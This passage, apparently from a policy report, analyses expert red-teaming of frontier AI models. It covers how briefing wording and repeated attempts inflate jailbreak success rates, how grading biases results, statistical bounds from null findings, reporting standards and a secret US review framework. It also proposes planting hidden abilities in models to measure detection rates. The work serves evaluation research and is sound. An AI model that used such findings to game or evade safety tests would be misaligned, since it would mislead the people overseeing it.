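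The averages for precision combine different results for physical and psychological harm. For physical harm, success fell steadily as the briefing became more precise, from 14.6 to 13.1 to 12.5 per cent. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7 to 16.0 per cent and then rose to 22.7. The sharpest drop for physical harm was on GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, from 13.9 per cent with the vaguest briefing to 5.1 with the next. Feffer and colleagues explain that naming a severe harm triggers refusals, while a broad request can avoid them.

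This matters for tests on weapons, where the team usually works from a precise scenario. If the safeguards are on, a precise briefing could produce fewer findings than a vague one and make the model look safer. Testing a helpful-only model should largely remove this effect, though the experiment didn't include one.

Feffer and colleagues compare these effects using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds by a factor of 1.24, and changing the target model by 1.31. These factors would raise a success rate of 17 per cent to about 20 and 21 per cent respectively. They conclude that what testers look for matters nearly as much as which model they test. That comparison is fair, but neither effect is large. Precision, length, examples and definitions together explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in their statistical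 model.

The results are probably also less certain than the number of attacks suggests. There were only 45 briefings, all based on five originals, and attacks from the same briefing are likely to resemble one another. The analysis adjusts for the original briefing, the kind of harm and the target model, but not for the individual briefing, so its very small p-values probably overstate the evidence. Repeating the experiment with a stronger model, first as attacker and then as target, gave the same main patterns, so they are less likely to be a quirk of one attacker.

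The simulation involved no people, and Feffer and colleagues don't present it as a substitute for a study with human testers. Earlier research that they review suggests that expertise affects how people interpret and question the way a problem is framed, so a virologist might ignore a poor briefing and follow her own judgement. Even so, she can't report on a risk that the briefing excluded. A short list of findings is therefore evidence about the briefing as well as the model.

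### How many attempts are behind a success

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if both refer to the same quantity and both measure it accurately. Their examples come from jailbreaks of older models, but the arithmetic applies to any model and any tester.

In one study they examine, a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests and a rival method on 31 per cent. But the new method had 392 responses to each request and needed only one good one, whereas the rival had a single response. If a request has a 1 per cent chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is

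1 − (1 − 0.01)^392 ≈ 0.98

The same weakness can look negligible or almost total depending on how many attempts the tester makes. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the model Llama 2. They made 50 attempts per request, at a setting that made the model's answers more random, and 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier evaluation had reported 31 per cent for the same plain requests with one attempt each, and 88 per cent for its best jailbreak with about 50 attempts per request. The two evaluations used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent power may have come from repetition.

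The same applies to expert tests. AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed its simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If AISI had reported only whether any of the ten attempts succeeded, a model with a 30 per cent chance of success per attempt would have passed 97 per cent of the time. A chemist who rephrases a question forty times and a colleague who asks it once may both write that they "obtained" a harmful answer, although an attacker could get the colleague's answer much more easily.

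Grading can also distort a comparison. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer half the time, and a judge grades 80 per cent of each model's answers correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rates of harmful answers can still be 60 per cent for one model and 46 per cent for the other. In their example, the judge catches 90 per cent of the first model's harmful answers but wrongly flags 30 per cent of its harmless ones (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60). For the second model, it catches 76 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 per cent of harmless ones. Their judges were mostly software, but human experts could also be lenient with one style of answer and strict with another.

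A test can also contain the wrong questions. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy, they found that only one clearly violated it, seven were borderline and two were harmless. If a model answered all ten, the attack success rate would be 100 per cent even though the model had done little wrong. This is a strong reason to involve domain experts before a test begins, since a general tester may not know which questions about a virus are routine and which are dangerous.

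### What a null result shows

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risk doesn't mean the risk is low, because bugs often escape detection, especially when testers have limited access or resources. It cites research on software tools that look for flaws in neural networks, so it gives no figure for human experts. But simple probability gives a rough idea of how much a null result can rule out.

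Suppose that every session has the same chance *p* of revealing a danger and that the sessions are independent. The chance that *n* sessions all reveal nothing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a blank would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

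*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, 150 sessions without a finding put the upper bound on the chance of a finding per session at 3/150, or 2 per cent. The true chance may be far lower, but the exercise alone can't rule out anything up to about 2 per cent.

Sessions by the same person are not independent, though. A virologist brings the same knowledge, habits and blind spots to every session, so if she found nothing in the first ten, she is less likely than someone new to find something in the eleventh. The correlation *ρ* measures how strongly the results of her sessions are related. It is 0 if the result of one session doesn't help predict the others, and 1 if all her sessions have the same result.

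To correct for it, score each session 1 for a finding and 0 for none, and let *σ*² be the variance of one score. If an expert has *m* sessions, their individual variances add up to *mσ*². Each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of sessions adds another *ρσ*². The variance of her total is therefore

*mσ*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*² = *mσ*² × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Independent sessions would have a variance of only *mσ*². The likeness inflates it by the factor in square brackets, so *n* correlated sessions contain about as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

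effective sessions = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

In an invented exercise, 150 one-hour sessions produce no findings and *ρ* is 0.3. If ten experts do 15 sessions each, the factor is 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2, so the 150 sessions count as about 29 independent ones and the bound is 3/29, or about 10 per cent. If thirty experts do 5 sessions each, the factor is 2.2, the sessions count as about 68 independent ones, and the bound is about 4 per cent. Treating all sessions as independent gives a bound of 2 per cent in both cases.

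The next table repeats the calculation for other invented values. It uses the unrounded formula because 3/*n* is too rough when there are few effective sessions.

| 150 sessions without a finding | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 experts, 1 session each | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 30 experts, 5 sessions each | 3% | 4% | 7% |
| 10 experts, 15 sessions each | 5% | 10% | 17% |
| 3 experts, 50 sessions each | 11% | 27% | 46% |

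Every exercise in the table lasts 150 hours, but the bounds range from 2 to 46 per cent. Total hours alone therefore don't describe an exercise. Anthropic's 2023 biology project, with its unstated number of experts, could belong in almost any row. (The project did find dangers, so the bounds themselves don't apply to it.)

Under this formula, adding experts lowers the bound more than giving the same experts more time. Doubling the time of the ten experts to 30 sessions each would lower the bound only from about 10.4 to 9.7 per cent by the rule of three. Hiring ten more experts for 15 sessions each would take the same number of extra hours and lower it to 5.2 per cent. However long the original ten continued, their work would never count for more than about 33 independent sessions (10/0.3).

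These figures are approximate because the correction matches the spread of the results but not the exact chance of finding nothing, which depends on how ability varies between experts. The 10 per cent bound is about right if a minority of experts can find the danger and the rest never will. If ability varies more gradually, a common statistical model (the beta-binomial) gives bounds of about 6 per cent for the ten experts and 3 per cent for the thirty, so the larger team still learns more from the same hours. None of the studies discussed here has measured *ρ* for expert red-teaming, so 0.3 is only an illustration.

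The calculation also assumes that different experts are independent, which is doubtful when they share a briefing, a model version and a set of tools. If sessions by different experts have a correlation of just 0.05, each session in the team of thirty is correlated with 145 sessions by other people, and the factor rises from 2.2 to 2.2 + 145 × 0.05 = 9.45. The bound then rises from 4 to about 17 per cent, so a poor shared briefing can undo most of the benefit of a large team.

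The formula also leaves out learning over time. An expert who is new to language models may get little from her first five sessions and much more from her last five, in which case a few long engagements could be more useful than many short ones. Thirty biologists with five hours each might spend most of that time learning how to question the AI model. The best way to divide the hours therefore depends on how quickly people learn.

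The model also does not account for the differences between experts and attackers. An attacker may know less biology than a PhD virologist and fail where she would succeed. But he may also have months instead of hours, or be much better at using language models, like the RAND cell that wrote the best-rated attack plan without any biological or operational experience. Attackers can also make many attempts. If each session had a 2 per cent chance of success, someone with 50 independent sessions would have about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^50). To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 independent sessions without a finding, far more than in any exercise described so far.

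Finally, the model treats a danger as something that an expert either finds or doesn't. In practice, she has to recognise the danger, which is hard if the idea is new, and the version she tests has to show what the released AI model can do. A mistake in either would affect every session, so more sessions would not correct it.

### The missing baseline

A positive finding shows that a model can give a dangerous answer. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that it doesn't show how much the model adds to what people could do anyway. If the same instructions are in a textbook, for example, the model may have saved an attacker only a few minutes. Red-team exercises tend to stop as soon as harmful content appears, and their reports rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could achieve with a search engine.

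Vaccaro and colleagues want at least three groups in a test: people without the model but with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone group shows whether the people contribute anything or merely pass on its answers. The main measure is the uplift ratio

*U* = performance with the model / performance without it

A ratio of 1 means no uplift. If nobody can do the task without the model, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has created a new ability. They argue that the ratio makes different studies comparable, but this is true only if a score of zero means no ability. On RAND's scale, an unworkable plan scored 1, so the ratio of 3.30/3.52 ≈ 0.94 has no clear meaning.

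A baseline also doesn't help much if the groups are too small. Because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend enough participants for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. When a study finds no difference, they recommend an equivalence test. The researchers decide in advance how large a difference would be harmless, and claim safety only if the data rule out anything larger. RAND's study had a baseline but was too small to pass such a test if the largest harmless difference were set much below one point.

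The usual reply is that red-teaming looks for existence proofs, not averages. A single working jailbreak proves that the safeguards can fail, and if one attacker is enough to cause harm, how often the average user would find it is irrelevant. Chouldechova and colleagues, who are strict about comparing rates, accept that red-teaming can be valuable without measuring anything, both for its examples and for revealing problems nobody had thought of.

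This reply is convincing for safeguard red-teaming and for much of cyber. For example, when GPT-6 Astra took full control of a hardened operating system, that showed it had the capability, and no control group was needed. The reply is less convincing for biology and chemistry, because developers define danger levels in those fields by the help a model gives someone, such as a novice. An expert who gets a correct protocol from the model has shown that the model can write one, but not that a novice could use it or would have failed without it.

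The time needed is a better argument against always requiring a baseline. A large study with human participants can take months, while new models appear much faster. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores and keeping human trials for spot checks and alarming predictions. That may work for small updates, but a benchmark can't predict much if every new model gets nearly full marks on it. A developer could also reuse the results of the group without the model, at least until the ordinary tools change. Those tools now include freely available AI models, so they change quickly.

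If a developer's experts find no danger, that result can support a claim of safety only with an estimate of how often such experts would have found a danger that was there. That estimate requires knowing how many people took part and what sessions and instructions they had.

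## What a common protocol would contain and what exists

Each developer decides for itself who red-teams a model, for how long and with what briefing. A common protocol would be a written procedure that settles these points for all developers, along with what testers try and how they score and report their findings. This would make different teams' exercises comparable.

Several organisations have published what they call standards, guidance or best practice for testing AI, but these documents fix different things.

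| What developers share | What it fixes | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What counts as red-teaming | Sort exercises by type |
| Process | Roles, steps, hours, rule for stopping | Compare how hard two teams looked |
| Scenarios and scoring | Imagined attacker, tasks, grades | Compare what two teams found |
| Reporting format | Facts that a report must contain | See where two exercises differed |
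| Access and independence | Model version, tools, funding, control of the text | Rule out some reasons for a difference |

Suppose two developers each report that their virologists got "moderate" help with a biological weapon. If the companies share only a definition of red-teaming, one may have hired three virologists for a day and the other twenty for a month. A shared reporting format would reveal this difference but wouldn't make the grades comparable. If both companies also followed the same process with equivalent versions of their models, their teams would have searched equally hard, but one team might grade an answer "moderate" and the other grade the same answer "low". The grades can be compared only if the companies follow the same process, give their teams equivalent access, and use the same scoring on equally difficult scenarios.

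### What developers have written down

Developers were already describing the lack of a common procedure as a problem in 2024. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) noted that developers may test for the same threat with different techniques, which makes it hard to compare the safety of their models. Ahmad and colleagues' paper for OpenAI that year advises on each step of an external exercise but sets no minimum number of testers or hours.

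In *No Safety Without Standards*, Lee (2024) repeated a common description of red-teaming as "more art than science". She proposed that developers send their results to a central body, which would place models on a single risk scale. Her plan relied on the 2023 executive order that the US government has since rescinded.

The Frontier Model Forum's later guidance is more detailed. Its brief on biology doesn't set a team size, qualifications or hours, but it divides the path to a biological weapon into six stages: ideation, design, acquisition, building, release and amplification. A common protocol could use this list to record which stages each team probed. If one team probed only ideation and design while another concentrated on acquisition, readers would then know that the two teams had tested different things.

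The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) sorts information about biological tests into three levels of disclosure. A public report can include the research question, a profile of the participants, the analysis method, the main findings and the study's limitations. Full threat models and detailed methods are for trusted networks, and specific vulnerabilities stay private. Some items may change level depending on the results, but the participant profile does not. OpenAI belongs to the Forum, but the tiers are only advice, so the company broke no rule by leaving its biology testers out of the system card for GPT-6 Astra.

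The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) outlines how member firms use outside testers to confirm safety claims, add independence or supply missing expertise. It covers what firms do "where appropriate", which leaves a lot to each firm's discretion.

### Rules for reports and for outside evaluators

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is much more exact. It is a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, written after consultation with 23 experts. A report that follows it names the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test, describes the human graders and how far they agreed, and states which results would have shown that a dangerous ability was present or absent. The report also discloses how long the developer had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about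 them.

STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a weak test. But outsiders can apply it without the developer's help. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al., 2025) uses it to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

McCaslin and colleagues leave red-teaming out of their checklist because they treat it as a separate method, though they note that many of the same considerations apply. If Anthropic had applied the relevant items to its expert panels for Mythos 5, readers would know how closely the experts' ratings agreed and what rating would have put the model at the higher danger level. Other items, such as the number of test questions, have no obvious equivalent in a free conversation. A checklist for red-teaming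 would also need new items, including each tester's field, the number of sessions per person, the briefing, and why the team stopped.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers access and independence. SecureBio, which helped develop it, has published an account of how it applies the standard. SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the public will get and another without safety filters or safety training. It states publicly if its access was insufficient. It chooses its own methods and never accepts funding that depends on the results. Developers see the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to redact confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings.

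These conditions would make an outside report easier to believe. They would do less to make reports comparable, because SecureBio's account contains no minimums for team size, qualifications or hours. And a developer that uses only its own staff has no outside evaluator whose independence the conditions could protect.

### What governments and standards bodies have added

NIST, the US standards institute, published a second draft of its guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025. The guidance is voluntary. It sets goals for developers, such as measuring the risk of misuse before release, but doesn't give a step-by-step procedure that two teams could both follow.

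NIST has also proposed a "zero draft", a starting text for an international standard on testing and evaluating AI. According to its outline, the draft will probably not prescribe particular methods, because these are changing too fast. NIST doesn't expect to maintain the text after handing it over, and will have no more influence on the result than a typical contributor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asked in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) for an appendix on advanced general-purpose models, since some of the practices developed for them are less relevant to other AI.

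ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies that would receive such a draft, have also started work on a part about red-teaming in their 42119 series on testing AI. In Europe, the Commission's 2023 request for standards doesn't require the European standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models. An ISO/IEC text would fill this gap only if the European bodies adopted it and the Commission then recognised it as a harmonised standard.

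In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government testing bodies whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, issued guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, explains that the guidance concerns automated evaluations, which score each item without direct human judgement. It therefore doesn't supply the missing protocol for expert panels, whose ratings are human judgements.

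The network has also discussed reporting. The open questions UK AISI lists include how flexible a report template should be and what evaluators should share. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test and document its methods, but would let them withhold hazardous datasets and the details of jailbreaks.

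The table shows what the more specific documents contain on the points that developers' reports most often omit.

| Document | Team and expertise | Time | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2024 paper | Advice on choosing testers | No minimum | Advice on recording findings |
| Frontier Model Forum, biology brief | Not set | Not set | Not set |
| Frontier Model Forum, reporting tiers | Profile can be public | Not listed | Three levels of disclosure |
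| McCaslin and colleagues, STREAM | Describe graders and people used as a baseline | State the time for interpreting results | Checklist for benchmarks |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | No required qualifications | Disclose the period of access | Disclose methods, results and funding |

None of the five specifies a number of hours or the qualifications an expert must have, so a developer could follow them all and still run an exercise that no other team could reproduce. They provide a good basis for a shared reporting format and shared conditions of access, but hardly any of the shared process and scoring needed to compare exercises.

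### The confidential American framework

The US government may already have a protocol that outsiders cannot read. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a separate voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence.

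The White House finished the framework by the start of August. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, then sued under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). By mid-September the group had received 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that almost everything of interest in them was blacked out.

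On 30 October the government refused to release the framework itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds.

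The seven-page document is probably too short for a detailed test procedure, so it may contain mainly the terms of participation. The tests would then be in the classified benchmarking process. The order describes only cyber benchmarking, so there may be no expert red-teaming, and nothing in it suggests that a virologist or a chemist is involved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted Astra and called the review "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results, or even confirm that a review took place.

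A secret procedure is "standardised" for the agencies that run it if they put every submitted model through the same tests and can compare the results, but nobody else can repeat it. Even a participating developer may not know exactly how its model was tested, because the order lets agencies share their assessments "as appropriate". A developer outside the process can't follow the procedure at all. Article 55 of the AI Act requires "standardised protocols" and applies to every provider of the most capable models, so a protocol that only invited companies can read is a poor candidate, however uniform the tests are.

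There are real reasons for secrecy. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed benchmarks for cyberattack could help attackers evaluate and improve their systems. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to fit their models to the test. An executive at Scale AI, which builds tests with the US government, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. The models learn the questions, so a high score no longer shows the ability the test was meant to measure. Semafor adds that a head start on new cyber abilities may be strategically valuable.

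The White House has gone further than these arguments. In TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a spokesperson said that the administration wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" even unclassified material to everyone. In Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the decision not to release the framework "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology by secret, voluntary rules. Semafor compared the framework with car safety tests and drug approval, whose methods are public, though it suspected that the government didn't have much to hide yet. Protect Democracy's lead counsel told Marcus that secret criteria invite corruption, as well as mistakes that openness could prevent.

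The last point is the most relevant to testing. AISI's incident report let other evaluators learn from its mistakes with internet access. If the American agencies make a similar mistake, outside specialists can't point it out.

Both concerns are easier to meet if the procedure is public and the questions are secret. Examination boards, for example, publish the syllabus and marking rules but keep the paper secret until the exam. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme of standardised evaluations on test data that developers haven't seen. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the tasks it shares. Where a report has to omit a sensitive detail, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give that detail to an independent third party, whose statement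 then appears in the report.

The arguments for secrecy justify hiding the attack tasks and perhaps the threshold for a covered model, but not who does the testing, how long it takes or how testers record a result, because this information would hardly help an attacker. But Bot Mutiny reports the government's position that it could not reasonably separate out any part of the withheld records for release.

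The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the obvious body to publish a procedure. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. But according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the centre has no permanent head and has since stopped publishing its research, so the US government now publishes less about how it tests models even though it has access to more of them.

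### Whether a common protocol is desirable

Advocates of a common protocol mostly worry about weak exercises that nobody can recognise as weak. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complaining of companies that "write their own tests and they grade themselves". With a common protocol, a developer that gave two chemists an afternoon with its model could no longer present this as equal to a month's work by a large team. A protocol might also save developers time. McCaslin and colleagues note that many teams prepare model reports under commercial deadlines, and that a clear standard reduces uncertainty about what to include.

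Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, want AI red-teams to borrow from computer security, which has long used formal rules of engagement. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming, none of which reported a pre-engagement stage, the preparation before an attack begins. Some of these teams may have prepared without reporting it, but the tests that reached real companies' systems in 2026 suggest that unclear scope is also a practical problem.

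One argument against a common protocol is that expert red-teaming is valuable because the tester can abandon the plan. A virologist who notices something odd in an answer should follow it up, even if the protocol prescribes a different question. Sinha and colleagues report the objection that treating AI red-teaming as a branch of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure while the field is changing quickly. They reject it because attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the AI or in ordinary software. That is a good reply for cybersecurity, but it doesn't help much with a biologist's conversation about a virus, where there may be no software weakness.

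Another danger is that developers will train models to pass a fixed script. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced emissions while it was running. A developer could produce a similar result without cheating. If every exercise used the same fifty questions about viruses, those questions would probably end up in the data used to train refusals. The model would then refuse them but might answer a new one.

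This objection is strong against fixed questions but much weaker against fixed working conditions. A developer can't train a model to defeat a rule that ten virologists get 15 hours each with a helpful-only version. It could choose undemanding virologists, so the rule would also have to cover how it selects them. A protocol could specify the model version, the fields on the team, the hours per person, the contents of the briefing and the grading scale, while letting each expert decide what to ask and when to change direction. This would give advocates of flexibility most of what they want and expose the weakest exercises.

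It would not fully satisfy those who want comparable results. Different experts notice different flaws, as the penetration test of a real network showed, so two teams with identical working conditions could still report different dangers. One remedy is to have the same team test both models. Suppose that panels rate a model's help on a 100-point scale. Some panels are stricter than others, which makes ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance within a panel adds another 5. (These numbers are invented.) If two separate panels each rate one model, the difference between their ratings has a standard deviation of

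√[2 × (10² + 5²)] ≈ 15.8

If one panel rates both models, its strictness affects both ratings equally and cancels out:

√(2 × 5²) ≈ 7.1

A gap of 15 points could easily be due to the choice of experts if each model had its own panel, but if one panel tested both, the same gap would be about twice the standard deviation and therefore better evidence of a real difference between the models. The calculation assumes that the panel is equally strict with both models and learns nothing from the first that helps with the second. If half the panel tested the models in the opposite order, such learning would distort the comparison less. Rival developers would also have to accept the same testers, which is realistic because SecureBio and Irregular already test models from several companies.

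Another remedy is to reserve some of each team's time for shared secret tasks and leave the rest free. In a 150-hour exercise, every team might spend 30 hours on the same tasks, which an independent body would write and regularly replace, and 120 hours following its own ideas. The shared tasks would indicate whether one team was stricter or less skilled than another, while the free hours would let experts find dangers that nobody had anticipated. The independent body would need its own domain experts, who are scarce and whom developers also want to hire.

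Even a protocol that specifies only the process can become outdated. For example, a 2023 rule that counted hours of conversation would miss most of what AISI's cyber specialists do now.

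## Whether expert red-teaming counts as state of the art

Expert red-teaming might be state of the art even though it lacks a common protocol. In German workplace safety, for example, companies that are ahead of their industry develop the state of the art in practice, and written rules don't always reflect it immediately, according to KAN's *The state of the art for hazardous substances at the workplace*.

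A developer defending its tests could argue as follows:

1. All leading developers have domain experts probe their models.
2. A method is state of the art if leading practitioners use it and it has proved itself in practice.
3. A method keeps its status even if some developers carry it out badly.

Therefore expert red-teaming is state of the art, and a developer that does it has met the standard.

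Even if all three premises are true, they establish only that developers use expert red-teaming. The argument still lacks evidence that the practice has proved effective. Each premise also has problems.

### Who uses experts

Public documents don't establish that all leading developers use domain experts. Anthropic describes its biology and chemistry panels in some detail, but several other developers publish too little to show whether a biologist or chemist took part. They may have used experts without reporting it, but anyone who claims that all leading developers use experts needs evidence.

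Counting only careful developers as "leading" would make the premise true by definition. Article 55 applies to the most capable models, whatever their developers' reputation for safety.

A better reply is to drop the word "all" from the premise. Under German law, a method can become state of the art before most practitioners have accepted it, so its use by a few advanced companies is enough. But those companies' exercises then set the level, and a developer that gives two chemists an afternoon with its model can't claim that its own red-teaming is state of the art.

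### Why common practice is not enough

KAN illustrates the difference between common practice and the state of the art with the recycling of railway sleepers. Workers have to remove the metal plates on which the rails rest, and the common practice is to do this by hand, outdoors or in partly enclosed areas. German labour inspectors intervened because workers' exposure to harmful hydrocarbons exceeded the legal limits. This led to a new procedure, now the state of the art, in which a worker in a ventilated cabin controls telescopic arms. A machine that removed the plates automatically would expose workers even less, but it doesn't qualify because nobody has put one into practice yet.

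German technical rules describe customary procedures as proven combinations of measures that an industry uses. KAN points out that such measures are not necessarily state of the art. A method can be widespread and proven and still fall short if a more effective one is already in use elsewhere. The second premise leaves out this comparison with other methods. Schmitz cites a definition that includes it, under which the state of the art consists of the methods available on the market that are most effective at achieving the law's protective aim.

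The American counterpart is a shipping case. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a sheltered anchorage, the Delaware Breakwater, in fair weather, then each lost the last barge in its tow in a gale. A government station broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, but neither tug had a working radio. Their owner hadn't supplied radios, and the masters' private sets were out of order.

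In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held the tugs liable even though most companies, like the tugs' owner, didn't supply radios. He reasoned that an industry can't set its own standard of care because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. Courts must decide what prudence requires, and some precautions are so important that they are required even if everyone omits them.

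That passage went further than the case required. A case brief, *The T.J. Hooper*, reports that the trial judge had found the use of radios almost universal. Hand disagreed and found no custom, since some tugs had radios and others didn't. He wrote that the court could then at least side with those who had thought the device necessary and call the others "too slack". The mix of practice among the tugs closely resembles the public record on expert red-teaming. The case supports a regulator who objects that a developer used no experts, and it doesn't help a developer whose only defence is that its rivals test the same way.

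An American court's decision on tugs doesn't bind anyone interpreting the AI Act, and the facts were also simpler. A radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. The case also offered a natural comparison. Four other tows had gone into the breakwater, and the masters who testified had received the morning forecast, so Hand could see what prudent masters did with the information. Nobody has made such a comparison for red-teaming by releasing similar models with and without it.

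US law also doesn't always separate custom from the state of the art. *Defensive Use of State of the Art Evidence in Strict Products Liability* (Spradley, 1983) identifies at least six uses of the term. These include customary practice in an industry, as well as uses that concern government standards, the limits of knowledge, and what is feasible at a reasonable cost. So a developer could truthfully call its tests "state of the art" in the customary sense and still fail to meet the standard in Europe.

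### What "proven" means when the harm is rare

A radio proves itself in every storm, whereas expert red-teaming is supposed to prevent events such as a biological attack, which are very rare with or without it. A clean record is therefore weak evidence. Suppose that each frontier model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of helping someone cause a catastrophe, and that 20 models are in use for five years. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that nothing happens in those 100 model-years is

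(1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 0.905

If expert red-teaming halves the risk, the chance is

(1 − 0.0005)^100 ≈ 0.951

A clean record is only about 1.05 times as likely with red-teaming as without it. The record would have to last about 6,000 model-years, or 300 years with 20 models, to be 20 times as likely.

Defenders of red-teaming can instead point to dangers that experts have found. Anthropic, for example, changed how it trained its models after its 2023 biology project. Such cases show that red-teaming can find problems and that developers sometimes act on them, but not how many problems the experts missed.

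But occupational safety measures can also be judged before anyone falls ill, because inspectors can measure how much of a substance workers are exposed to. The telescopic arms, for example, could be judged better without counting cancers among railway workers. The equivalent measure for red-teaming would be a detection rate, the share of known dangers that experts find.

Developers could measure this rate with planted dangers. Researchers would train a model to explain a harmless stand-in for a dangerous technique, but only in response to certain kinds of questions, and wouldn't tell the experts what to look for. If 18 of 20 separate panels found the planted ability, the measured detection rate would be 90 per cent, which would rule out a true rate below about 72 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The main weakness is that planted dangers may be easier to find than real ones.

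Such a test also covers only hazards that somebody has thought of. Spradley distinguishes hidden risks that are known but can't be detected in a particular case from those that nobody knows about. Suppliers of donated blood once knew that some of it carried hepatitis but couldn't tell which. Doctors prescribed the drug DES to pregnant women for years before anyone knew that it could cause cancer in their daughters. Planted dangers can show whether experts detect the first kind of risk, but not whether an expert would recognise a risk that nobody has imagined. The chance that she might is one of the main reasons for letting her depart from a script.

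One could also argue that the law shouldn't demand this much proof. Samwald and colleagues include the precautionary principle in the Code, particularly for risks that can't yet be fully assessed with the available data. This is a good reason to require expert red-teaming before anyone has measured its detection rate, but it doesn't prove that the method works. A regulator who relies on the principle should describe expert red-teaming as a sensible precaution and be ready to replace it if something better appears.

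### One method or a family name

The third premise is plausible for ordinary safety equipment. A builder who hangs a fire door upside down has done bad work, but fire doors remain a good way to stop a fire. An inspector can see the mistake by comparing the door with the manufacturer's drawing.

Expert red-teaming has no such drawing. Two exercises can differ in the number of experts, the hours, the version of the model, the briefing and the scoring, and these choices can determine whether a null result means anything. "Expert red-teaming" may therefore be more like "surgery", a word that covers many operations. A court asks whether a particular operation was a suitable way to treat a particular patient, not whether surgery is state of the art.

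A defender can reply that the exercises all meet the same basic definition, which is enough to determine whether a developer has done expert red-teaming at all. A company that ran only benchmarks has not, regardless of how many hours red-teaming should take or how it should be scored. But the shared features are not enough to distinguish a good exercise from a poor one.

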